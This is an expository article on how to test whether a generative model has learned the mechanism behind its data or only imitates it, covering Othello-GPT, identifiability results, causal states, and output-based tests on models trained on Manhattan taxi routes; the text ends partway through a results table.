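# How to tell whether a generative model has learned a mechanism or only imitates its output

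## What it means to learn a mechanism rather than imitate its output

A generative model is a computer program trained on a body of data to produce new data of the same kind, such as text, images, video or the moves of a game. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the output resembles the data. In statistical terms, the training data are a sample from a probability distribution, which assigns a likelihood to every possible item, and the model has to approximate that distribution. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) points out that the model does this from a finite sample and without explicit access to the laws behind the data.

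A process with its own parts and rules produced those data. A model that reproduces the data well may or may not contain anything like that process, and its outputs alone are often not enough to tell whether it does.

### A model trained only on lists of moves

Many generative models build their output one element at a time. At each step the network puts a probability on every possible next element, given the elements so far, and the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the steps:

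$$p(x) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots p(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1}).$$

Language models are trained to predict the next word or word fragment, and Othello-GPT is trained the same way on moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built this small network for *Emergent World Representations* to find out whether such training produces more than a collection of correlations.

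In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The main training set held 20 million games of random legal moves, each recorded only as a list of the squares played, with no board, colours or rules. The network was trained only to predict the next square in a list from the squares before it. On games outside the training set, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

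A person who wanted to name legal moves would keep track of the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that the move list and the rules together determine the board completely. Working it out still takes some bookkeeping, because a disc can change colour many times in a game. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) gives an average of 2.2 flipped discs per move. The network either does some version of this bookkeeping or relies on what Li and colleagues call "surface statistics", regularities about which moves tend to follow which.

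If Othello-GPT tracks the board, it does so in the computation between input and output. A network processes its input in stages called layers, and Othello-GPT has eight. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced and computes 512 new ones for every move in the list. These numbers, called activations, change with the input, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training.

A *factor* is a variable that shapes the data, such as the position of an object in a video or, in Othello, whether a given square is empty, black or white. The word also refers to the quantity inside a network that supposedly represents that variable. A *mechanism* is the process, with its variables and rules, that produces the outputs. In Othello, it consists of the squares of the board and the rules for placing and flipping discs. *Imitation* means producing outputs like those of a process without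 representing and using its variables and rules. A network that imitates still has its own mechanism, since a long list of correlations can also produce moves. The question is whether a network's mechanism corresponds to the one that produced the data.

### Five claims

"The model has learned Othello" can mean at least five things:

1. The model does not merely copy items from its training data.
2. Its outputs match the distribution of the data.
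3. Its activations encode a given factor.
4. It uses that factor to produce its outputs.
5. Its rules for the factor hold under conditions that training did not cover.

Researchers often discuss this under the heading of "world models". *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term has no precise definition. Some researchers apply it to a model that passes tests on its outputs (claim 2), others only to one with the right internal variables (claim 3 or 4). In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) recall heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

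Each claim commits us to more about the inside of the model than the one before, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. For example, a table listing every possible game with its probability would match the distribution perfectly, yet it would only copy.

Claim 1 requires good performance on items the model cannot have copied. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello-GPT on 20 million games. They excluded all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which make up a quarter of all possible games. The model's error rate was 0.02%. This rules out recall of whole games, but the model could still be relying on patterns in short runs of moves. The result is also weak evidence about whether the model gives each continuation its proper weight.

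Claim 2 depends on the proper weights, so a score for legal moves is weaker evidence for it than it looks. A network that always played the same legal move in a given position would score perfectly but generate almost none of the variety in the data. Generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators, often produce samples that look right but come from only part of the distribution, a fault known as mode collapse. Othello allows an unusually exact check because we can know the ideal prediction, which we can't for English prose. If the training games are generated by choosing each move uniformly from the legal ones, the model should give every legal move equal probability and every other move zero.

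Even a perfect match doesn't show how a model produces its output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a program that predicts the board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. It makes no mistakes, but it seems unhelpful to call the table a model of the game. Statisticians use the term "identifiability" for the general question of whether the available evidence singles out one explanation.

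Claim 3 therefore requires a look at the activations. Following the definitions of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, write $w$ for a game in progress, $\alpha(w)$ for its list of moves, $f_1$ for the network's computation up to some layer and $f_2$ for the rest. The activations at that layer are $z = f_1(\alpha(w))$ and the output is $f_2(z)$. Let $\varphi_1(w)$ be the factor, say the state of square E6. The activations encode the factor if there is a *simple* function $g$ such that

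$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w)$$

to a good approximation. In practice researchers train a small model, a probe, to serve as $g$. The word "simple" is doing a lot of work. The activations may preserve the whole list of moves, and a sufficiently complicated $g$ could then replay the game by itself and find a board in a network that had never computed one.

A second condition is that no equally simple function should recover the factor from the raw input, since otherwise the claim would be trivial. Whether a square is occupied fails this condition, because you can tell by checking whether the square appears in the list of moves or is one of the four that start full. The colour of a disc meets it, because colour depends on every earlier flip. A probe that reads colour is therefore better evidence of learning than one that reads occupancy.

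Information can sit in the activations without affecting anything, which is why claim 4 is separate. Let $g$ now read the whole board, including whose turn it is, let $h$ pick out the moves that the network treats as legal, and let $\varphi_2$ be the rule that leads from a board to its legal moves. If the network works from the board, then

$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z)).$$

An accurate network with a readable board satisfies this equation on every ordinary game, however it computes its answer, because the board determines the legal moves. The equation is therefore informative only for activations that no ordinary game produces, which is where Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing it. Experimenters do this by altering the activations until the probe's output for a disc changes from black to white. They then let the network finish its computation and check whether the predicted moves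 suit the altered board. Claims 3 and 4 do not always hold together in practice. Brodjian and colleagues found the board easy to read in all of their Othello networks, yet each simplification of the game's rules made edits to the board less effective.

Tests confined to familiar conditions cannot establish Claim 5. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted trajectories accurately, even in solar systems it had not trained on. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on the planet at each point. A network that had learned to use Newton's variables should have picked this up easily. Instead, it predicted the forces poorly, and the formula that best summarised its predictions did not resemble Newton's law and changed with the slice of data.

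This is strong evidence that the network's accurate predictions did not rest on a single law that it could apply to a new task. It is weaker evidence about what the activations contain, since further training may fail to use information they hold. The follow-up *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the reason for the failure as still unclear. Claim 5 also needs a stated range. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "local" if it operates only for some states of the world, and they suspect that general-purpose systems will have local world models at best.

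### Phenomenal models and generative sufficiency

Philosophers of science drew a similar line well before neural networks made it pressing. A *phenomenal* model reproduces a pattern and contains nothing about how the pattern arises. The philosopher Carl Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, collects examples. Ptolemy's epicycles give the positions of the planets but not the reason they move. Balmer's formula,

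$$\lambda = 3645.6\,\frac{n^2}{n^2-4},$$

yields the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, in ångströms (put in $n=3$ and out comes the red line at about 6562), without a word on why hydrogen emits at those wavelengths and no others. Hodgkin and Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse in 1952 that apply to many kinds of neuron in many species, and they insisted themselves that the equations did not explain it.

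Craver holds that a model explains something only if the model's parts correspond to the parts of the thing it models. He and David Kaplan made this into a two-part requirement. The variables in the model must correspond to components or properties of the real mechanism, and the dependencies among those variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) adopts this requirement. Claim 3 is about the first part, and Claims 4 and 5 are about the second.

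Social scientists who simulate societies person by person call success at the phenomenal level *generative sufficiency*. A simulation is generatively sufficient for a pattern if running it produces the pattern. Joshua Epstein, who made this the standard of his field, called it "a necessary, but not sufficient condition for explanation" (quoted in *ABM fundamentalism*, 2016).

Zhao and colleagues use a hypothetical simulation to show why believable output is not sufficient evidence of a mechanism. Language models play the users of a social network, the users polarise into camps, and human judges find the posts believable. The same polarisation could have come from the prompts that set up each user, the pattern of who follows whom, the algorithm that ranks posts, or some mixture. Zhao and colleagues cite a review of 35 such simulations, 22 of which relied on believability as their main test.

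### Where the difference matters

The difference between learning a mechanism and imitating its output is clearest with counterfactual questions, such as which moves would be legal if the disc on E6 were white. If no legal game can reach the altered board, no list of moves describes it, so the question can't be put to Othello-GPT through its input. An experimenter can still get an answer by changing that square inside the network, but only if the network works from an internal board rather than from correlations among moves. Craver defends explanatory models on these grounds, arguing that they cover more possible circumstances and give more control.

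A scientist may want a model mainly for its internal variables. Kepler's ellipses predicted orbits very well but applied only to orbits. Newton's laws recovered the ellipses and extended to force and gravity in general. Someone who hopes to extract a new law from a network trained on observations needs the network to have learned something like Newton's laws, and its accuracy on orbits will not show whether it has.

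Changed conditions are a problem even for people who care only about prediction. *Gears vs Behavior*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical contest to predict how a wheel turns when someone turns a crank on the other side of a closed gearbox. The winning statistical model predicts very well but contains no information about the gears, so it is equally consistent with a box of three gears and a box of five. If someone then attaches a motor that spins the crank faster than any hand could, or throws a switch that disconnects the gears, the model has no basis for a prediction.

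The essay's real-world example is the Phillips curve. Almost a century of data showed low unemployment when inflation was high. Central banks began to pursue higher inflation, people came to expect it, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment were both high. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted that the relationship would break down, using models of how individuals form expectations.

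### When prediction is enough

Many users don't need a model that has learned the mechanism. Craver grants that people who only want to predict a system's performance can use simulations with very unrealistic internal workings. Particle physicists, for example, train generative networks to produce results similar to those of detector simulations, but faster, because simulating how particles pass through a detector takes enormous computing time. The original simulator already gives them the mechanism, so they need only speed and claim 2 from the network, not claim 4. They still have to check carefully that its output matches the simulator's because, as Diefenbacher and colleagues warn, a generative network has no built-in diagnostic for what it is missing. *Gears vs Behavior* also concedes that a black box can predict very well when data is abundant and conditions are stable.

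Some philosophers also reject the premise that only mechanisms explain. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2020) argues that certain models of how people recognise and categorise objects meet the standards for good explanation without being mechanistic. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Craver and Siegel (2024) reply that other critics conflate a problem about phenomenological laws with one about purely phenomenal models. The dispute is partly about what "explain" means, and the five claims do not depend on its outcome.

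Another objection is that learning a mechanism is a matter of degree, so "has learned the mechanism" is the wrong kind of statement. Craver places models on a continuum from rough sketch to complete description. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think that many networks mix a world model with miscellaneous heuristics, and they cite evidence that Othello-GPT does so. *Gears vs Behavior* argues the opposite, that having any internal structure at all is a yes-or-no matter and that the first step away from the black box is the important one. Both views can be right, because a network either uses the colour of E6 or doesn't, but how many of its predictions depend on that colour, and over what range of positions, is a matter of degree. To be testable, a claim about a learned mechanism therefore has to name the factor, the outputs and the range of conditions.

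## Why matching outputs cannot show what was learned

Claim 2, that a model's outputs match the distribution of the data, is already hard to establish, because an evaluator has only a finite sample of real data to compare the model with. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on what an evaluator can learn from such a sample. It measures the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in average value over a chosen class of test functions. If the class contains every function with values between 0 and 1, this distance is called total variation. An evaluator who has to pick the better of two models by total variation can guarantee only that the chosen model is at most about three times as far from the true distribution as the rejected one. When the number of possible items is infinite, a larger sample or a better method cannot improve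 that factor. With a finite number $N$ of possible items, a sample proportional to $N$ is enough to avoid this limit, but a black-and-white image of 64 × 64 pixels has $2^{4096}$ possible versions.

Even if a model's outputs match the data perfectly, it may have learned something other than the process that produced the data. The reasons involve conditions outside the training data, hidden factors, and how much a predictor needs to remember.

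### Two functions that agree wherever there is data

The *support* of a training distribution is the set of inputs or conditions that it can produce. Take a network that learns to predict $y$ from $x$, with training data in which $x$ always lies between 0 and 1, and compare two functions it might learn:

$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = x + \max(0,\, x-1).$$

The functions $f(x)=x$ and $g(x)=x+\max(0,x-1)$ are equal up to $x=1$, but at $x=2$ they give 2 and 3, and at $x=3$ they give 3 and 5. If the training data has $y=x$ with $x$ always between 0 and 1, every example fits both functions perfectly, and so does every test example from the same source. More examples from that source could not distinguish the functions, because $x$ would still be between 0 and 1.

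The second function is nothing exotic. The operation $\max(0,\cdot)$, known as a ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks, so $f_2$ needs only one extra unit. Write the network's prediction as $\hat y = x + w\max(0, x-1)$, where $w$ is a weight. Training adjusts a weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error, and on the support that effect is zero:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}(\hat y - y)^2 = 2(\hat y - y)\max(0,\,x-1) = 0.$$

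Unless something else changes $w$, it keeps its random initial value. Two networks with identical training records can therefore produce different outputs as soon as $x$ exceeds 1.

The same problem arises when someone asks how a physical system would behave under a changed law. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, point out that no amount of data from inside the support can settle such a question unless something restricts how the changed quantity enters the dynamics. Their remedy is to supply the restriction by hand. The system's rate of change has to take the form

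$$G(z;\theta) = \theta\, g(z) + h(z),$$

where $z$ is the state, $\theta$ is a physical parameter such as gravity, and the network learns $g$ and $h$. If it gets both right over some range of states, its prediction is right for every value of $\theta$, as long as the system stays in that range. Two points fix a straight line, so in principle data at two values of $\theta$ are enough to reach all the others.

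Wang and colleagues tried this on simulations of an electromagnetic cavity, a grid of charged particles and a shallow fluid. Their structured models predicted well for unseen parameter values, while equally large networks without the structure performed at chance or worse. The structured models also failed when tested on a parameter whose form they had not been given, such as the exponent in a power law, with errors between 7 and a billion times larger than under familiar conditions. Models given the missing form succeeded, so network size was not the obstacle. But Wang and colleagues knew the right form because they had the simulators. Someone studying an unknown system has to guess it, and the straight-line formula will still extrapolate if the guess is wrong.

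### Hidden factors behind the same data

A user who never leaves the support can ignore all this. Hidden factors are a problem even inside it.

Let $M$ be an explanation of the data and $P_M$ the distribution of data that it implies. The explanation is *identifiable* if

$$P_M = P_{M'} \;\Rightarrow\; M \sim M',$$

where $\sim$ means "the same, apart from differences declared harmless". For hidden factors, the harmless differences usually include order and units. It doesn't matter whether position is factor 1 or factor 2, or whether its unit is the inch. A factor that mixes position with brightness is another matter.

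Many image generators start from random numbers, which a network $g$ turns into an image. Suppose there are two of them, where $z_1$ sets the horizontal position of a disc and $z_2$ its brightness. They are independent, and each follows the standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The image is $x = g(z)$. Now let $R$ rotate the pair by 45 degrees, so that $z' = Rz$:

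$$z'_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z'_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The new numbers each have mean 0 and variance $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$, and their covariance is $\tfrac12-\tfrac12=0$. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so $z'$ has the same distribution as $z$. A second generator can start from $z'$, undo the rotation and then apply $g$, which gives $x = g(R^{-1}z')$. It produces the same images with the same probabilities.

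The second generator's internal variables are different, though. Undoing the rotation gives $z_1 \approx 0.71z'_1 + 0.71z'_2$ and $z_2 \approx -0.71z'_1 + 0.71z'_2$. Raising $z'_1$ by one unit therefore raises the position by about 0.71 and lowers the brightness by the same amount, while raising $z'_2$ by one unit raises both by about 0.71. Neither $z'_1$ nor $z'_2$ is the position or the brightness, yet no one can tell from the images, however many there are, which generator produced them.

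When $g$ is linear, this problem is peculiar to the Gaussian, whose two-dimensional version is perfectly round. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces the problem back to at least the 1950s and explains that non-Gaussian factors solve it. Two independent uniform factors, for example, fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of one number forces the other towards the middle. The rotated numbers are no longer independent, so anyone who assumes independent factors can reject them.

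With nonlinear $g$ this escape closes. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved the following. Let $z$ have $d>1$ factors with a density of the form $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$, which means that the factors are independent. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, and yet

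$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } z.$$

In other words, every new factor depends on every old one.

The proof is the rotation example with a change of shape on either side. Let $F$ apply to each factor its own cumulative distribution function, which makes the factor uniform between 0 and 1. Let $\Phi^{-1}$ turn each uniform number into a standard Gaussian one. Rotate or reflect the result with an orthogonal matrix $A$ that has no zero entries, then undo the two earlier steps:

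$$f = F^{-1}\circ\Phi\circ A\circ\Phi^{-1}\circ F.$$

For uniform factors this warps the square onto itself, and the nonlinear generator $g\circ f^{-1}$ absorbs the warp.

The two generators produce identical data, so a method that finds the true factors for one has found thoroughly mixed factors for the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that infinite data would not help. The theorem assumes that the factors are independent (though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without this), that the learner sees only samples of $x$, and that $g$ can be any function. Real data may have structure that a method could exploit, so Locatello and colleagues do not call the task hopeless in practice. However, they tested more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to pick out the good ones without labels.

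### What restores identifiability

Restricting $g$ can exclude the rotated generator. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that assumptions about which factors influence which observed variables can be enough to determine the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each one. If one factor affects only the left half of an image and another only the right half, each rotated factor affects both halves, so an assumption of sparse influence rules out the rotated generator. The position and brightness of a single disc wouldn't satisfy such an assumption, because they affect the same pixels.

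A milder restriction requires $g$ to be piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. *Toward the Identifiability of Comparative Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes a proof by Kivva and colleagues that many such models are identifiable up to a linear transformation. A rotation is a linear transformation, so this result does not rule out rotated latent variables.

The other way is to record something besides $x$. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) describes models whose factors are independent given an extra observed variable, such as the recent history. Suppose this variable is the time of day, and at night the disc's position has variance 4 instead of 1. The covariance of the rotated numbers at night is then $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$, so they are no longer independent, which rules out the 45-degree generator. This method needs the extra variable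 to take many distinct values, which *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) notes can be difficult to obtain.

Interventions on the process itself provide another kind of evidence. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists proofs that causal factors can be recovered from observations made before and after an unknown intervention, or from time series with known intervention targets. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) allows interventions that change several factors at once, as long as the mechanisms change enough between environments. An earlier result it cites requires at least $2n+e+1$ environments for $n$ factors with $e$ links among them, or 15 environments for five factors with four links. Its own result requires more because it also recovers the causal graph. Biologists sometimes have data of this kind,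 and *Beyond identifiability* (2026) gives the example of CRISPR experiments that disturb several genes at once. Text and image collections from the web rarely come with a record of interventions.

Othello-GPT has no random $z$ to rotate, but one can still ask whether two next-move predictors with the same outputs must have similar activations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study networks whose last step compares a vector $u(x)$ for the input with a vector $v(y)$ for each possible output:

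$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(u(x)\cdot v(y)\big).$$

If two of these networks assign exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors span all the available dimensions, then by an existing theorem their final representations satisfy $u(x) = A\,u'(x)$ for some fixed invertible matrix $A$. Exactly matching outputs therefore determine the final representation up to a linear map, which is more than the discussion so far would suggest. They don't show how the earlier layers produce that representation, and one network could look up what the other computes.

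Nielsen and colleagues proved that two networks can have almost identical output distributions while no linear map relates even their final representations. For example, suppose six labels are arrows at 60-degree intervals around a circle, and each input has a vector of length 1 along the arrow for its correct label. If the arrows have length 20, the correct label beats each of its neighbours by odds of $e^{10}$, about 22,000 to 1. We can then shuffle the labels and their inputs around the circle, so that "cat" is between "lorry" and "ship" instead of "dog" and "deer". This changes the geometry but hardly changes the outputs, and longer arrows make the difference in outputs as small as you like. Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The construction relies on near-certain predictions, so it is weaker evidence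 about Othello-GPT, whose best prediction spreads probability over several moves.

### The best predictor may not need the true state

So far the data have failed to single out the true variables. It can also happen that perfect prediction has no use for them.

Computational mechanics, a theory of patterns in processes that unfold over time, makes this precise. Let $h$ and $h'$ be two possible histories of observations. They belong to the same *causal state* if they give every possible future the same probability:

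$$h \sim h' \iff P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h').$$

*Computational Mechanics* proves that the causal states predict as well as the full history, and that they are the only set of states that does so with the least possible memory. Memory here means entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$ bits, where $p_i$ is the probability of being in state $i$. By the support argument, however, two minimal predictors may still differ on histories that have probability zero.

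A clock with six positions, 0 to 5, advances one position per tick and shows only whether its position is odd or even. From 0, 2 and 4, the next displays are odd, even, odd and so on; from 1, 3 and 5, they are even, odd, even and so on. There are therefore two causal states, and a model that remembers the last display and predicts the opposite never makes a mistake. It needs one bit of memory, whereas storing the clock's position takes $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits.

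Suppose the clock displays its exact position once, at the start, and only odd or even from then on. An observer could now work out the position at every tick from the history, just as one can work out an Othello board from a list of moves, but the best predictor still doesn't need the position. More generally, *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* warns against confusing the hidden states of a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state drives the observations, with the states of a predictor.

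Brodjian and colleagues studied a version of Othello that keeps the standard rule for placing discs but removes the flipping. Every game then produces the same checkerboard pattern, filled in a different order, so a disc's square determines its colour. A network can therefore predict perfectly without representing colour separately from the square. All attempts to change a disc's colour inside the trained network failed.

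Brodjian and colleagues conclude that using a larger network doesn't solve this problem. Once a network predicts almost optimally, a larger one would not become more accurate by keeping distinctions that the causal state leaves out. Training therefore doesn't reward those distinctions, but this doesn't prove that they will be absent. A perfect predictor must distinguish at least the causal states, and a large network may well distinguish more.

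That minimum also supports using outputs as evidence. If the clock rang a bell at position 0 and was otherwise silent, all six positions would be separate causal states. A perfect predictor of the whole future would have to distinguish them. But a model that rereads the history at each tick and predicts only the next tick could treat five of the positions alike, because none of them is immediately followed by a bell. A network that merely stored the entire history would also distinguish all six, without containing anything like a clock.

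Changing what happens in the training data can change the causal states. Brodjian and colleagues use a version of the definition in which two histories are equivalent only if they give the same predictions under every possible future input from outside. If the odd-or-even clock had a button that made it display its position, positions 0 and 2 would have different futures when someone pressed it. A model trained on records with button presses would then have to track the position to predict well. In Rayworld, a simulated world of moving discs, unpredictable changes of viewpoint served the same purpose as the button and made the network's internal state easier to edit.

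### Diverse data and a preference for simple solutions

Defenders of large models can reply that real training differs from these toy cases because the data cover a vast range of conditions and training favours simple solutions. A table of special cases grows with the data, while the rules of Othello stay the same length. With enough variety, the true mechanism should therefore be the simplest solution that fits the data.

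Weight decay, a common way to favour simple networks, adds a penalty for the square of each weight. Training data between 0 and 1 don't constrain $w$, so the penalty shrinks it towards zero and, of the two functions, the network settles on $y=x$. That may be the true function. But if $x$ is how far a spring is stretched and $y$ is the force, the spring may stiffen beyond $x=1$, making the true function $y = x+\max(0,x-1)$. The training data and the penalty would be the same, so the network would still settle on $y=x$ and be wrong for stretches beyond 1. More varied training data would help only if they included such stretches.

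Weight decay doesn't favour the true generator over the rotated one. If $g$ begins with a matrix of weights $W$, the rotated generator begins with $WR^{-1}$, which has the same dimensions and the same sum of squares. A preference for weights that are exactly zero could favour one of the two, but it would favour the true generator only if that one had more zeros. More images of the same kind don't help either. Locatello and colleagues conclude more generally that a method needs both a preference for certain solutions and data for which those solutions are the true ones.

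In the clock example, the two-state predictor is simpler than the six-position mechanism and exactly as accurate, so a stronger preference for simplicity makes the network less likely to track the position. Training on records of more clocks with no button, even a million more, wouldn't change that.

Still, some evidence supports the reply. In experiments on synthetic data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks had more similar representations. Their output distributions were also closer, as measured by a distance that does guarantee similar representations when it is small. But networks with similar representations may share the same shortcut. Standard Othello provides better evidence, because the network of Brodjian and colleagues learned only from move lists and did compress them into a representation of the board that the researchers could edit. They hypothesize that complicated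 rules leave few representations that are simpler than the board and predict equally well. The reply therefore holds only if the true variables are the simplest way to predict the training data. A network's accuracy on those data can't show that they are, because a simpler shortcut, if one exists, would be just as accurate.

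## Testing for a hidden state through the model's outputs

A perfect predictor treats two histories the same way if the same futures can follow both. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) based two tests on this principle that examine only a model's outputs. The tests apply when the process behind the data has a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, and the experimenter knows those states and rules.

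### Continuations that separate two states

A *deterministic finite automaton* is a formal description of such a process. It starts in one of its states and reads a sequence of symbols. Each symbol takes it to a definite next state or, if illegal in the current state, to a reject state that it can never leave. On a street map, the states could be intersections and the symbols directions. "East" then leads to the next intersection if a street runs east, and otherwise to the reject state.

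By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, the smallest automaton for a set of sequences has exactly one state for each group of histories with the same legal continuations. So for any two of its states, at least one continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. Causal states group histories in the same way, but by the probabilities of their continuations rather than by which continuations are legal.

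The continuation that separates two states may be long, and then a check of the next move will miss the difference. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, and four in a row doesn't end the game. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal if the column has room. Now take a model that ignores the game and gives every column probability 1/7. All its moves are legal unless some column is full. With 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of states with no full column is

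$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993.$$

A test of the next move over all states would therefore put this model above 99%, although it contains no information about the board.

Two boards are empty except for column 1, which holds 998 discs on board A and 996 on board B. All seven moves are legal on both. The shortest sequence of moves that distinguishes the boards is three more discs in column 1, because the third fits on B but not on A. The random model allows this sequence from both boards because it allows every sequence.

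Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model permits exactly the legal next moves after *every* history, it also permits exactly the legal sequences. They say that such a model "recovers" the automaton. The example shows that a model can be right after 99% of histories and still be far from recovery. Recovery in this sense depends only on the model's outputs.

### Compression and distinction

The *boundary* between states $q_1$ and $q_2$ is the set of continuations that are legal from $q_1$ and illegal from $q_2$, but legal from both up to the last symbol. For boards B and A, the boundary contains the move sequences (1, 1, 1) and (1, 5, 1, 3, 1). It doesn't contain (1, 1, 1, 4), because the third move is already illegal from A.

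To find a model's own boundary, an experimenter has to decide what the model permits. Neural networks give every symbol at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues set a threshold $\varepsilon$, usually 0.01. The model *accepts* a continuation after a history if each symbol in turn has a probability above $\varepsilon$. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be histories that lead to $q_1$ and $q_2$, let $L^m(s)$ be the set of continuations that the model accepts after $s$, and let $B$ and $B^m$ be the true boundary and the model's. Then

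$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B(q_1,q_2)\cap (L^m(s_1)\setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B(q_1,q_2)|},$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B^m(s_1,s_2)\cap (L(q_1)\setminus L(q_2))|}{|B^m(s_1,s_2)|}.$$

Recall is the share of the real differences between two states that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's outputs for the two states that are real. The random model in cumulative Connect-4 has a recall of 0 for every pair of distinct boards.

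The *distinction test* samples histories that lead to different states and reports both numbers. The *compression test* samples two histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary is then empty, so any continuation that the model accepts after one history and rejects after the other is an error. A model's full boundary is usually too large to list, so Vafa and colleagues drew 30 continuations from the model after one history and checked whether the model accepted every symbol in them after the other. The pair scores 1 if it did and 0 if it rejected any symbol.

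Neither test is enough without the other. The random model treats all histories alike, so it would have a perfect compression score.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote each ride as an origin, a destination, a list of directions and an end marker. They did not give the network the map. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

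The study uses three training sets. In the first, which has 120 million symbols, every ride follows the shortest path. The second has 1.7 billion symbols and uses shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, to imitate traffic. The third has 4.7 billion symbols of random walks. All the networks use the architecture of the language model GPT-2.

| Training rides | Next move legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
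|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The trained networks are almost indistinguishable on the usual checks. The shortest-path network found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination, but it failed the compression test for nine states out of ten. The random-walk network told different states apart almost perfectly but failed to treat two routes to the same state alike half the time. That failure appears only in longer continuations. When Vafa and colleagues checked single next moves, the same network had a compression score of 1.00.

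More training doesn't explain the advantage of random walks. The noisy-shortest-path network was just as large and processed about 8.4 billion symbols in five passes through its data, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk network, but the noisy-shortest-path network still had the lowest compression score of the three.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's rides. They had the network generate rides for 6,400 pairs of origin and destination, and traced them on a map with all the intersections but no streets. For each move, their algorithm added the matching real street if there was one. Otherwise, it invented a street of limited length, choosing the endpoint from which the ride could continue longest. The resulting map has streets labelled northwest that head east, and others that would need flyovers.

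Random slips would produce some false streets even if the network had a perfect map. As a control, Vafa and colleagues therefore took correct rides and mislabelled turns at random, at the network's error rate. The map from these rides was much closer to the real one than the map from the network's rides. This rules out isolated random slips as the explanation, but not more systematic errors, such as those of a network that has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position.

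In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues introduced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. Random detours used any legal turn, while adversarial detours used the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. The table gives the share of rides that were still valid.

| Training rides | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
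|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
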